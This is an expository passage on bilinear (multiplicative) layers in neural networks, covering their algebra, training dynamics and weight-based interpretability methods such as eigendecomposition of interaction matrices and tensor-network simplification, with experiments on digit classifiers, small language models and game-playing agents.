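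Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, arrives at the same layer by starting from attention. Each hidden unit scores the token x against itself, using its own query and key matrices, which multiply into a single matrix M to give the score xᵀMx. With 2,048 units and d = 768, the M matrices would hold 1.2 billion weights. Replacing each M with the product of one column vector and one row vector turns the score into a product of two weighted sums, (l·x)(r·x), as in a bilinear layer. Breslow suggests using several such products per unit as a compromise between a single product and a full matrix, but presents the account as an interpretation and tests none of it. Without an activation function, this compromise is a wider bilinear layer in which groups of products share their output weights.

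### A bilinear layer by hand

Take two inputs, two products and two outputs, with these weights:

- L has rows (1, 2) and (1, −1)
- R has rows (3, −1) and (1, 1)
- D has rows (1, −3) and (0, 1)

For the input x = (2, 1), the projections are Lx = (4, 1) and Rx = (5, 3). Their elementwise product is (20, 3). Multiplying this by D gives 20 − 3·3 = 11 for the first output and 3 for the second.

Multiplying out the brackets gives formulas that hold for every input. The first product is (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂², and the second is (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) = x₁² − x₂². The two outputs are then

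y₁ = 5x₁x₂ + x₂²
y₂ = x₁² − x₂²

which again give 11 and 3 at (2, 1). The x₁² terms have cancelled in y₁, although both products contain one. Looking at a single row of L or R can therefore mislead, and methods for reading the layer work instead with the combined coefficients, arranged in an interaction matrix for each output.

A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) points out that the inputs for which such a quadratic output exceeds a threshold can instead fill the inside of an ellipsoid or the space between two curved surfaces.

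### Products and squared neurons

A squared neuron, or squaring unit, computes (w·x)². The difference-of-squares identity from the ReLU construction,

4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)²

turns any product into two of them. In the example above, the first product equals ¼(4x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − 3x₂)². At (2, 1) that is (81 − 1)/4 = 20, as before. In the other direction, a bilinear unit whose rows in L and R are equal is a squared neuron.

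A bilinear layer with h products can therefore compute anything that h squaring neurons can, and 2h squaring neurons are enough to reproduce the bilinear layer. Theorems about squaring networks thus carry over to bilinear ones with at most a factor-of-two change in width. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) writes each output as a weighted sum of d squares, where d is the number of inputs, so the number of squares needed for a single output need not depend on h.

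Researchers also use the term quadratic neuron for a unit that computes a general quadratic, xᵀAx + w·x + c. With d inputs, the matrix A has d² entries, or about 590,000 when d is 768. A squared neuron is the case where one vector of d weights determines A, and a product of two weighted sums needs two such vectors.

### Bilinear pooling is a different operation

Image researchers also use the word "bilinear" for a different technique, bilinear pooling, which takes two feature vectors at each location in an image, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and sums each product over all locations. Two vectors of 512 features produce 262,144 numbers, which usually go straight to a classifier. The network that computes the features normally has activation functions.

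A bilinear layer works on one position at a time, whereas bilinear pooling sums over the image. The layer also computes a limited number of learned products instead of all the pairwise ones, and a network can stack many such layers. Low-rank bilinear pooling is closer to a bilinear layer because it replaces the full set of products with an elementwise product of two projections, but the two projected vectors often come from different sources, such as an image and a question.

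### What multiplication adds

Dauphin and colleagues trained three versions of their convolutional language model on a corpus of almost a billion words. The perplexity was 115 with linear layers and 61 with bilinear layers, and gated linear units lowered it by about 20 more. In this setting, the multiplication accounted for most of the improvement over the linear model and the sigmoid for the rest. Shazeer found that bilinear layers performed slightly better than sigmoid-gated ones in transformers, where attention and normalisation supply other nonlinearity.

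Theory also gives some reason to expect an advantage over ReLUs. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and Dekel (2023) proved that networks with multiplication can approximate certain classes of smooth functions with far fewer layers and neurons than ReLU networks. Like the approximation theorems for polynomials, this result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of the gated variants, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, propose that gating speeds up training. They study the neural tangent kernel, a table that shows, for each pair of training examples, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide two-layer network, adding a second projection multiplies each entry of the table by approximately x·x′/d,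 where x and x′ are the two examples and d is their dimension. For inputs whose entries have variance 1, this factor is about 1 when x and x′ are the same example and close to 0 when they are unrelated, so training on one example changes the network's outputs on the others less.

The theorem compares ReGLU with ReLU for random Gaussian inputs, with more examples than input dimensions. The ratio of the table's largest to smallest eigenvalue, which governs the worst-case speed of gradient descent, grows like n/d² for ReGLU and n/d for ReLU, where n is the number of examples. The extra factor comes from the second projection, so the same mechanism should operate without an activation function, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. In experiments that included GPT-2 and an image transformer, Lyu and colleagues found that gating helped models fit the training data faster but barely changed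 the gap between training and test loss.

### What products cost a network that cannot multiply

For factors between −1 and 1, Yarotsky's zigzag construction needs about 64 ReLUs to approximate one product with an error below one millionth. Approximating 2,048 products that precisely would take about 131,000 ReLUs.

A network with fewer layers needs more units to reach high precision. Yarotsky's lower bound for a single hidden layer extends to k hidden layers, where the number of units must grow at least in proportion to ε^(−1/(2k)) for a permitted error ε. Cutting the error a hundredfold multiplies this bound by 10 with one hidden layer, 3.2 with two and 1.6 with five. The bound holds because U units in k layers can make at most (2U)ᵏ straight pieces along a line, and following a curve to within ε takes on the order of 1/√ε pieces. It applies to every smooth function that is not a straight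 line, not only to products.

Smooth activation functions approximate products much more efficiently than ReLU. Swish(z) + Swish(−z) is very nearly z²/2 when z is small, so two Swish units can approximate a square, and four a product, if the inputs are scaled down and the output is scaled up to compensate. Scaling the inputs down tenfold gives 0.9992 for the square of 1. Greater accuracy requires larger output weights but no more units. Networks with Swish or GELU therefore need far fewer units to approximate products than the ReLU results suggest.

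Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, asked what it costs to remove products of two input-dependent quantities from a transformer without changing its output at all. They allow three kinds of operation:

- linear maps with fixed weights and constants
- functions of a single number, such as squaring or the sigmoid
- copying, rearranging and selecting values, including selection by comparison

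For one attention head with N tokens and vectors of length d, computing all the query–key scores takes at least N² evaluations of functions of one variable, and combining the values with the attention weights takes at least Nd. Both bounds have been proven for any choice of functions and any depth or width.

As long as the selections stay the same, every output is a linear function of the inputs plus a weighted sum of the single-number functions' results. The N² scores are quadratics with no terms in common, so no score is a weighted sum of the others plus a linear function. Computing them therefore takes at least N² separate nonlinear results.

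The theorem assumes that the calculation is exact and that the queries, keys, values and attention weights can be any real numbers, although the attention weights in a transformer are positive and sum to one. The theorem also assumes that each step of attention has its own replacement, so it does not rule out a method that never computes the scores. It does not cover approximations or networks trained from the start without products.

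The theorem's minimum is small, since softmax already computes N² exponentials per head. The construction that Salishev and colleagues give uses squares and needs far more evaluations, about N²d for the scores. In one block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, it makes 61 times as many evaluations as the original. On a graphics processor it took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long as a version that allowed products, a slowdown they attribute to their construction rather than to the theorem's minimum. All ten of the edge-device chips they surveyed can multiply two vectors elementwise, so hardware is rarely a reason to avoid products.

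### How the two branches affect each other's training

Multiplication also changes how a layer learns. Consider one bilinear unit, y = c(l·x)(r·x), where l and r are its rows of L and R and c is its output weight. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to y, the gradients are

- for l: g·c·(r·x)·x
- for r: g·c·(l·x)·x

Each branch's update is proportional to the other branch's current output. In a ReLU unit, the corresponding factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not.

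The starting values of two weights, a and b, affect how well gradient descent can train their product. Suppose the target for ab is 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)² and the step size is 0.1. If both weights start at 0.1, the first step raises each by only 0.0099, and if both start at zero, neither ever changes. If both start at 5, the first step takes each to −7, and the product goes from 25 to 49, further from the target. Bilinear layers therefore depend on a sensible starting scale, and normalising their input helps to maintain it.

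In a gated linear unit, the gradient to the linear branch is multiplied by the sigmoid gate's output, which is between 0 and 1. The gradient to the gate branch is multiplied by the linear branch's output and the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most ¼. Dauphin and colleagues compared this unit with an older gate that also applied tanh to the other branch, so that both branches could shrink the gradient. The gated linear unit trained faster and reached a lower perplexity.

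In a bilinear layer, multiplying l by 10 and dividing r by 10 leaves the output unchanged, and so does swapping l and r. Breslow shows that putting an activation function on one branch, as most gated units do, generally removes both symmetries, except that ReLU still allows rescaling by positive numbers. SwiGLU still allows a similar rescaling between its up and down projections, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that such rescaling changes the gradients even though the function stays the same. In the bilinear example, the gradient for l becomes ten times smaller and the gradient for r ten times larger. If l and r started out balanced, r now changes 10,000 times as fast as l relative to the size of the weights. Plain gradient descent does not correct this imbalance, because with very small steps ‖l‖² − ‖r‖² stays constant throughout training.

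The coupling between the branches may sometimes be useful. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that a gated layer suppresses a feature until both branches have learned to respond to it, which keeps unstable early features from driving the attention layers above. The effect persisted when GEGLU replaced SwiGLU, so the paper attributes it to the multiplication rather than the particular activation function. But both gates contain an activation function, so the experiment does not show whether a bilinear layer would behave the same way.

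## Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

The combined coefficients of a bilinear layer form one matrix for each output, which standard linear algebra can decompose without running the network on any data. Sharkey proposed bilinear layers for this reason in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). Pearce and colleagues then developed methods for analysing these layers and tried them on image and language models.

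### One matrix for each output

Multiplying out the brackets in output k of the layer D(Lx ⊙ Rx) gives

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

B is the three-way array from the previous section, with the output index moved to the front. Fixing that index at k leaves a square matrix Bₖ, and the layer's kth output is xᵀBₖx.

This matrix contains more information than the output depends on. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of the entries in positions (i, j) and (j, i) matters. Any square matrix splits into two parts:

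Bₖ = ½(Bₖ + Bₖᵀ) + ½(Bₖ − Bₖᵀ)

In the right-hand part, the entry in position (i, j) is minus the entry in position (j, i), so the two cancel and the part contributes zero for every x. The left-hand part is the symmetric interaction matrix, Q. Each diagonal entry of Q is the coefficient of a square, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of a product.

The first output of the layer worked by hand earlier was 5x₁x₂ + x₂². Its B₁ has rows (0, −4) and (9, 1), and averaging B₁ with its transpose gives Q, with rows (0, 2.5) and (2.5, 1). Swapping L and R turns B₁ into its transpose, with rows (0, 9) and (−4, 1), but Q stays the same. Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their interaction matrices Q agree for every output, so Q discards the arbitrary choices in L, R and D and keeps everything that affects the output. If the layer has biases, the constant input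 that represents them adds a row and a column to Q.

### Eigenvectors of an interaction matrix

A symmetric matrix of real numbers with d rows has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1. Multiplying Q by vᵢ only rescales it, by a real number λᵢ called its eigenvalue. Q is then the sum of the matrices λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and putting this sum into xᵀQx gives

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)²

Each term is the squared component of x along one eigenvector, multiplied by a fixed weight. No term involves two eigenvectors, so the contributions add up.

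For the product x₁x₂, Q has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½, so

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, this is 4 − 1 = 3. The formula is the difference-of-squares identity again, obtained here directly from the matrix.

A single product (l·x)(r·x) has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(l·r + ‖l‖‖r‖) and ½(l·r − ‖l‖‖r‖). They are equal and opposite when l and r are perpendicular, and one is zero when l and r are parallel, as in a squared neuron. An output that sums thousands of products can have up to d nonzero eigenvalues.

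If most of the eigenvalues are small, a few terms describe the output well. Keeping only the k eigenvalues with the largest absolute values gives the closest matrix to Q that has rank k, or k nonzero eigenvalues. The error in the output is then at most |λ|·‖x‖², where λ is the omitted eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. This bound holds for every input, and Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds might support safety guarantees. However, the bound can be loose. After RMSNorm, ‖x‖² equals the number of entries in x, so with 512 entries, omitting eigenvalues with absolute values up to 0.01 allows an error of up to about 5.

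The ranking also ignores the data. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue has no practical effect if real inputs never point along it.

### Why an activation function blocks the derivation

The ReGLU unit max(0, l·x)(r·x) equals (l·x)(r·x) when l·x is positive and 0 when it is negative, so no single Q can describe it. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes ordinary ReLU layers as dividing the input space into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear map plus a constant. The weights determine the map in every region, but there are usually far too many regions to list, and finding the relevant one requires a specific input.

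A smooth activation function such as Swish does not divide the input space into regions, but a matrix of pairwise coefficients still leaves out its higher-degree terms. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* proposes a compromise, a gate function called Signed Quadratic Shrink that is meant to perform like SwiGLU while keeping the weight structure of a bilinear layer. With this gate, the formula xᵀQx is no longer exact.

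Sharkey describes the obstacle in terms of features, which are directions in a layer's input or output that each represent something recognisable. Suppose the input is a weighted sum of features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …. A linear layer's output is then a sum with one term per feature, and a bilinear layer's has one term per pair of features. A ReLU unit's output can't be broken down this way. If three features contribute 2, −1 and −3 to its input, adding the −1 to the 2 lowers the output from 2 to 1. But when the −3 is already there, adding the −1 changes nothing because the output is already 0.

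We can write any elementwise activation as a vector of multipliers applied to Wx. For ReLU the multipliers are zeros and ones. In general we can find them only by running the layer, so using them to explain the layer is circular. In a bilinear layer the multipliers are Lx, a linear function of the input.

Sharkey's larger aim is to understand a network without listing every feature. Researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which they call superposition. Some have conjectured that the number of features could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, in which case no one could check a large model feature by feature. Sharkey hopes instead to learn how each layer builds its features from simpler ones, much as a programmer understands a program from its code without seeing every run. He calls this part of the note speculative, and the note contains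 no experiments.

The problem is also still large when working with pairs. With 2,048 input features, each output has about 2.1 million pairwise terms, counting each feature paired with itself. If only 30 features are active at a time, only 465 of those terms matter for a given input, but they may be a different 465 for the next input.

### Three ways to analyse the layer

The choice of method depends on what is already known about the layer's inputs and outputs. If both have known features, a change of coordinates turns B into a table of interactions between those features. Each entry is how much a pair of input features adds to an output feature when both input features are active at strength 1.

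Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, did this in a one-layer transformer, where the input and output features can be the tokens themselves. The bilinear layer receives the current token's vector plus whatever attention has brought from earlier tokens. Sharkey had shown that the output of such a layer expands into products of the current token with itself, the current token with an earlier one, and two earlier tokens. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg looked up the products that raise the probability of a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights belonged to a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or colon. They needed no sample text, but their model was simplified, with only one layer and no normalisation. The weights also show only what happens once attention has selected a token, because a softmax still determines how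 much attention each token gets.

In deeper models the features are unknown, and researchers usually find them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training it requires a dataset, so an analysis that uses it is no longer based only on the weights.

If only the outputs are understood, an eigendecomposition can find the input directions that affect them. For an output direction u, the weighted sum of the interaction matrices is Q = u₁Q₁ + u₂Q₂ + …, and the eigenvectors of Q are the input directions that raise or lower the output along u. In a classifier, u can be the row of the final weight matrix that produces a class's score. In the middle of a language model, u usually has to come from a sparse autoencoder.

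If neither the input nor the output directions of a layer are understood, higher-order singular value decomposition can find the dominant ones on both sides. It flattens each output's interaction matrix into one long row, stacks the rows and applies an ordinary singular value decomposition. This gives pairs of output directions and interaction matrices, ordered by size, and each of these matrices has its own eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a handwritten-digit classifier. The most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the slant of their top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe, and the researchers judged the results no easier to interpret than a separate analysis of each digit. They expect the method to be more useful,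 but to need more computation, when there are many outputs.

### Handwritten digits

The small digit classifier began with a linear layer that turned the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into 512 numbers. A bilinear layer followed, and a final linear layer produced ten scores, one per digit. Each digit therefore had 512 eigenvectors, which Pearce and colleagues mapped back to pixels and displayed as images.

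Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the largest positive eigenvalue was 0.14 and the largest negative was −0.18. The two leading positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5 in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly matched features that suggest other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. On a similar set of clothing images, the leading eigenvectors picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

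The main patterns also recurred across training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained models of six sizes, five times each, and compared eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the top eigenvector, the similarity between models of the same size was 0.8 to 0.9. Similarity was lower between models of different sizes. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the top eigenvectors of a model with 30 hidden dimensions had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 with their closest matches in a model with 300. Discarding all but ten eigenvectors per digit in the 300-dimensional model lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

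Training affected how readable the eigenvectors were. Without added noise, they gave large weights to pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images removed these patterns. Accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with moderate amounts, then fell to 97.2% with the most. The paper's main text says that noise also reduces the number of important eigenvalues, but the measurements in its appendix show an increase. The appendix reports that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number.

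The decomposition can also explain individual decisions. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the model classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 least. A 2 with a flat top and a steep stroke matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than the eigenvectors for 2, and the model misclassified it as a 7.

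### Eigenvectors that mix concepts

The decomposition is exact, but its eigenvectors may not be meaningful. The term λ(v·x)² is the same for v and −v, so it is large when an image overlaps strongly with either the positive pixels of v or the negative ones, but not both. One eigenvector can therefore respond to two unrelated patterns. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts showed 1s of different slopes.

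Eigenvectors can also be misleading when read one at a time. For the leading positive eigenvector of the digit 1, the three images with the highest activations were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this effect.

Another difficulty is that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, while meaningful features need not be. Suppose an output is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are two features of length 1 at an angle of 45°. One eigenvector lies halfway between a and b, with eigenvalue 1.71, and the other is perpendicular to it, with eigenvalue 0.29. Together they reproduce the output exactly, but neither matches a or b. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are also unstable, because a tiny change in the weights can rotate them by a large angle.

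Language is likely to make the mixing worse, because each input involves only a few of a very large number of possible features. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg examined the word "swim" in their one-layer model. Because the eigenvectors for "swim" alone mostly reflected grammar that applies to any verb, the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. Several of the resulting eigenvectors made sense. One responded to aquatic animals as the subject, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. But the leading positive eigenvector mixed "love to", which can come before any verb, with putting on clothes, which relates to "swimsuit".

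### A hidden rule and adversarial images

The digit experiments have no known solution to check against, so Pearce and colleagues also tried a task that has one. It came from a public challenge to work out the rule a classifier had learned. The classifier labelled an MNIST image "true" if it closely resembled a particular image of a 1 or the same image with light and dark reversed. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. The decomposition does not work on the original classifier, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task.

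They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue was 0.19, and the others shown were 0.02, −0.02 and −0.04. The leading eigenvector revealed the target image and was enough to perform the task. The eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation. Unlike the other image models, this one benefited greatly from biases, which supply the threshold for deciding that an image is similar enough.

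The method did recover a rule from the weights, but the rule suits the method unusually well. A squared projection is large both for a pattern and for its opposite, which is almost exactly what the rule requires. A rule that needed many interacting patterns would be a harder test.

The adversarial images tested whether the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions. An adversarial mask is a pattern that makes a classifier go wrong when added to its input. Pearce and colleagues calculated masks from the ten leading positive eigenvectors, without training or running the model. Each mask had a dot product of 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the others, to avoid activating those by accident. A mask made from an eigenvector for the digit 3 did not look like a 3, but adding it to images of other digits pushed the model towards classifying them as 3s. Averaged over masks from three eigenvectors,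 accuracy fell much further than it did with the same masks with their pixels shuffled.

For a model trained without noise, they also built masks that exploited the overfitting visible in the eigenvectors by changing only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of examples. Shuffled pixels are a weak comparison, however, because established attacks use the model's gradients and can be much stronger than random noise. The experiment supports the claim that the eigenvectors affect classification, but not that they are the best way to find a model's weaknesses.

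### A negation circuit in a small language model

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer language model with bilinear feed-forward layers and about 33 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to obtain features, then looked for a circuit, a small set of interactions that together perform a recognisable function.

The circuit they present handles negation. In a story about danger, the next word is likely to be negative, but after "not" a positive word such as "safe" becomes more likely. An output feature in the fourth layer, which they call "not good", is active on words like "not" and "never" and raises the probability of positive words. Its largest interactions were between input features for bad things, such as dangerous actions, and input features for negation. Features of both kinds interacted negligibly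 with themselves, so the output feature needs both kinds to be present.

The interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, like the eigenvalues of x₁x₂, so the pair acts roughly like a single product of two nearly perpendicular directions. A sentiment feature alone has about the same component along both eigenvectors, so their contributions nearly cancel. Adding negation strengthens the positive contribution.

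This is the clearest example of explaining a language model's computation from its weights, but Pearce and colleagues say they picked it by hand. The two eigenvectors' combined output had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, which accounts for about 44% of its variance. The correlation rose to 0.76 at large activations. The analysis covers only one layer, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers produce the input features.

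### Low-rank features in larger models

To test whether such simplicity is typical, Pearce and colleagues also measured many features in the TinyStories model and in two models trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. In a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, they approximated every output feature of a sparse autoencoder by its leading eigenvectors. They then correlated the approximation with the feature's activation on the inputs where the feature was active.

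The average correlation was about 0.65 using a single eigenvector and rose steadily as more were added. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Among nine randomly chosen features of the largest model, the two-eigenvector correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

Leaving out inputs where the real feature is inactive makes the task easier, because an approximation could score well and still be large on those inputs. Pearce and colleagues left them out because they regard small activations as mostly noise, and they report that correlations for inactive features were generally lower.

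The results also depended heavily on how long the autoencoder was trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation, two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
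| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The language model's weights were identical in all five cases, so the differences came entirely from the output directions that the autoencoders supplied. The five autoencoders had almost the same reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality. Pearce and colleagues interpret the rise in correlation as a hidden transition near the end of training, which would mean that well-trained autoencoders find directions the layer computes in a simple way. This is plausible and would make the correlation a useful check on autoencoders. But the average correlation was still rising at the longest training time, so the experiment does not establish where it levels off. A low correlation could reflect a complicated feature or an autoencoder that needed more training.

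Evidence from larger models is scarce. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) mentions only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse this kind of multiplicative structure in language models. Most current models use SwiGLU, so applying the method to one would first require further training to convert it to bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues tried this conversion on a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

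### Agents that play video games

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extends the method to convolutional networks trained by reinforcement learning. It starts from a simplified version of IMPALA, a standard network for game-playing agents, and replaces each convolution followed by a ReLU with the elementwise product of two convolutions. It changes the fully connected layer in the same way. On the easy versions of four games from ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the bilinear agents matched and sometimes outperformed the ReLU agents. The comparison somewhat favours the bilinear agents, because each product uses two sets of convolution weights instead of one.

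A convolution applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, so its interaction matrix Q describes pairs of values within a patch. For 3 × 3 patches with 32 channels (32 numbers at each position), Q has 288 rows and columns. Its eigenvectors are small filters, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the filters' squared outputs.

Researchers studied an agent that plays a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. To find the output direction that represents cheese, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal values, on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without. The probes detected the cheese almost perfectly from the outputs of the network's residual blocks. The researchers then decomposed the preceding bilinear convolution along the probe's main direction. The leading positive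 eigenfilter responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and the leading negative one suppressed the other patterns.

This explains only part of how the agent represents cheese. The main direction accounted for 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 directions to account for 90%. When the probes read only the bilinear convolutions' outputs, before the residual connection added the input back, their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%) ranged from 0% to 69%. This suggests that much of the information about the cheese probably reached the probes through the residual connections.

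Oozeer and colleagues also removed eigenvectors to see which ones the agent needed. In the last hidden layer, keeping one eigenvector for each action was enough to solve nearly 100% of the 20 test mazes, although many other eigenvalues were not small. This result is informative, at least for those mazes, because the layer's outputs combine many products.

The result for the convolutions is much less informative. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel fully restored the agent's performance, but this removes nothing, because each channel is a single product and has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. With only one eigenfilter per channel, the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves.

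The eigenfilters remained hard to interpret without data. Oozeer and colleagues report that even the images that activated an eigenvector most strongly usually didn't help explain it. They also found the decomposition more useful for breaking a probe for a known concept into smaller parts.

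## Analysing several bilinear layers together

An interaction matrix describes a bilinear layer in terms of that layer's own inputs. In a stack, those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so analysing each layer separately does not explain what the network does with an image or a sentence. Multiplying the layers out into a single polynomial would explain it, but the polynomial would be far too long to write down. For example, three layers of the form Ax ⊙ Bx, each with 256 inputs and a constant, have about 400,000 weights. Each output of the stack is a polynomial of degree 8, and a general polynomial of that degree in 256 inputs has about 5 × 10¹⁴ coefficients.

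### Redwood's attempt to sort terms by order

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to expand small language models anyway, but it never published the work. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe it from memory in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* and give no measurements.

Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". This choice accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's loss, whereas researchers often pick behaviours that look easy to explain. Greenblatt rewrote the model as a sum in which first-order terms gave each word's separate effect on the prediction, second-order terms corrected for pairs of words, and so on. The method worked better on custom "polynomial language models" than on the standard architecture of the time.

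The computation required grew quickly. By fifth order the expressions were huge chains of tensor multiplications, and the team put a lot of work into software to make them practical to compute. The models also combined a great many small rules, such as attending slightly more to a word if it was capitalised, and some terms partly cancelled others. Greenblatt found no simple way to write the rules down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. Greenblatt now thinks the approach was probably wrong because it does not match how the models work, but adds that the evidence comes only from small models.

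Better algebra can make such an analysis take less work, but it can't shorten a long list of rules. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) argues for language models built from bilinear layers and a bilinear form of attention, but expects Redwood's expansion to fail on them too, because the number of terms still grows exponentially.

### Storing the polynomial as a tensor network

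A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a tensor network stores a large tensor as several smaller ones that are multiplied and summed together. The three-way array of a bilinear layer is a tensor with three indices. Each layer above the first multiplies pairs of outputs from the layer below, so the tensor network for a three-layer stack is a tree with one copy of the top layer, two of the middle layer and four of the bottom layer. The copies of a layer are identical, so the computer stores each layer only once.

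The tree also makes some calculations on the full array cheap. The inner product of two arrays multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the inner product of an array with itself is its squared norm. Take the product (l·x)(r·x), whose array has the entries lᵢrⱼ, and a second product (l′·x)(r′·x). The inner product of their arrays is

(l·l′)(r·r′)

With 768 inputs, two dot products replace a sum over 589,824 entries.

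The same rule applies one layer up. If one network multiplies its hidden values y₁ and y₂, and another multiplies y₁′ and y₂′, the inner product of the two results is that of y₁ with y₁′ times that of y₂ with y₂′. The upper layer therefore needs only a table of inner products between the two networks' hidden values, called a Gram matrix. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give a procedure that starts with the identity matrix as G and updates it at every layer. Apart from a constant factor, the update is

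G ← ½ D[(LGL′ᵀ) ⊙ (RGR′ᵀ) + (LGR′ᵀ) ⊙ (RGL′ᵀ)]D′ᵀ

where L, R and D belong to one network and L′, R′ and D′ to the other. The two terms in the square brackets allow for the fact that swapping L and R leaves a layer's function unchanged. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of G add up to the inner product of the two networks. Each extra layer doubles the degree but adds only a few matrix multiplications.

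### The χ-net and its simplification

Dooms and colleagues designed the χ-net to exploit this structure. In their main example, a linear layer turns a greyscale photograph of a house number into 256 numbers. Three layers of the form Ax ⊙ Bx follow, each with a constant 1 appended to its input, and a final matrix produces ten scores, one per digit. The layers need no D, because the next layer's matrices can absorb it.

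After training, an algorithm called ODT rewrites the network in three steps:

1. **Orthogonalise.** Working upwards, the algorithm flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output. It factors this matrix into RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. It keeps Q as the layer and multiplies R into both inputs of the next layer. The network's function stays the same, but the norm of its entire array of coefficients now equals the norm of the final matrix.
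2. **Diagonalise.** Working downwards, the algorithm computes a Gram matrix for each set of hidden values. The eigenvectors are directions among those values, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the whole network's squared norm depends on its direction.
3. **Truncate.** The algorithm deletes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

The second step accounts for how later layers use a direction. Suppose the lower layer computes 100x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and the upper layer squares x₃x₄ and does not use 100x₁x₂. ODT gives x₁x₂ an eigenvalue of zero, whereas an analysis of the lower layer alone would rank it first.

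The difference was large in the trained model. Dooms and colleagues compared ODT with a singular value decomposition of each layer on its own, using an effective dimension that gives little weight to minor directions:

| Hidden values | Each layer alone | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Input to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Input to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Input to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Output of layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

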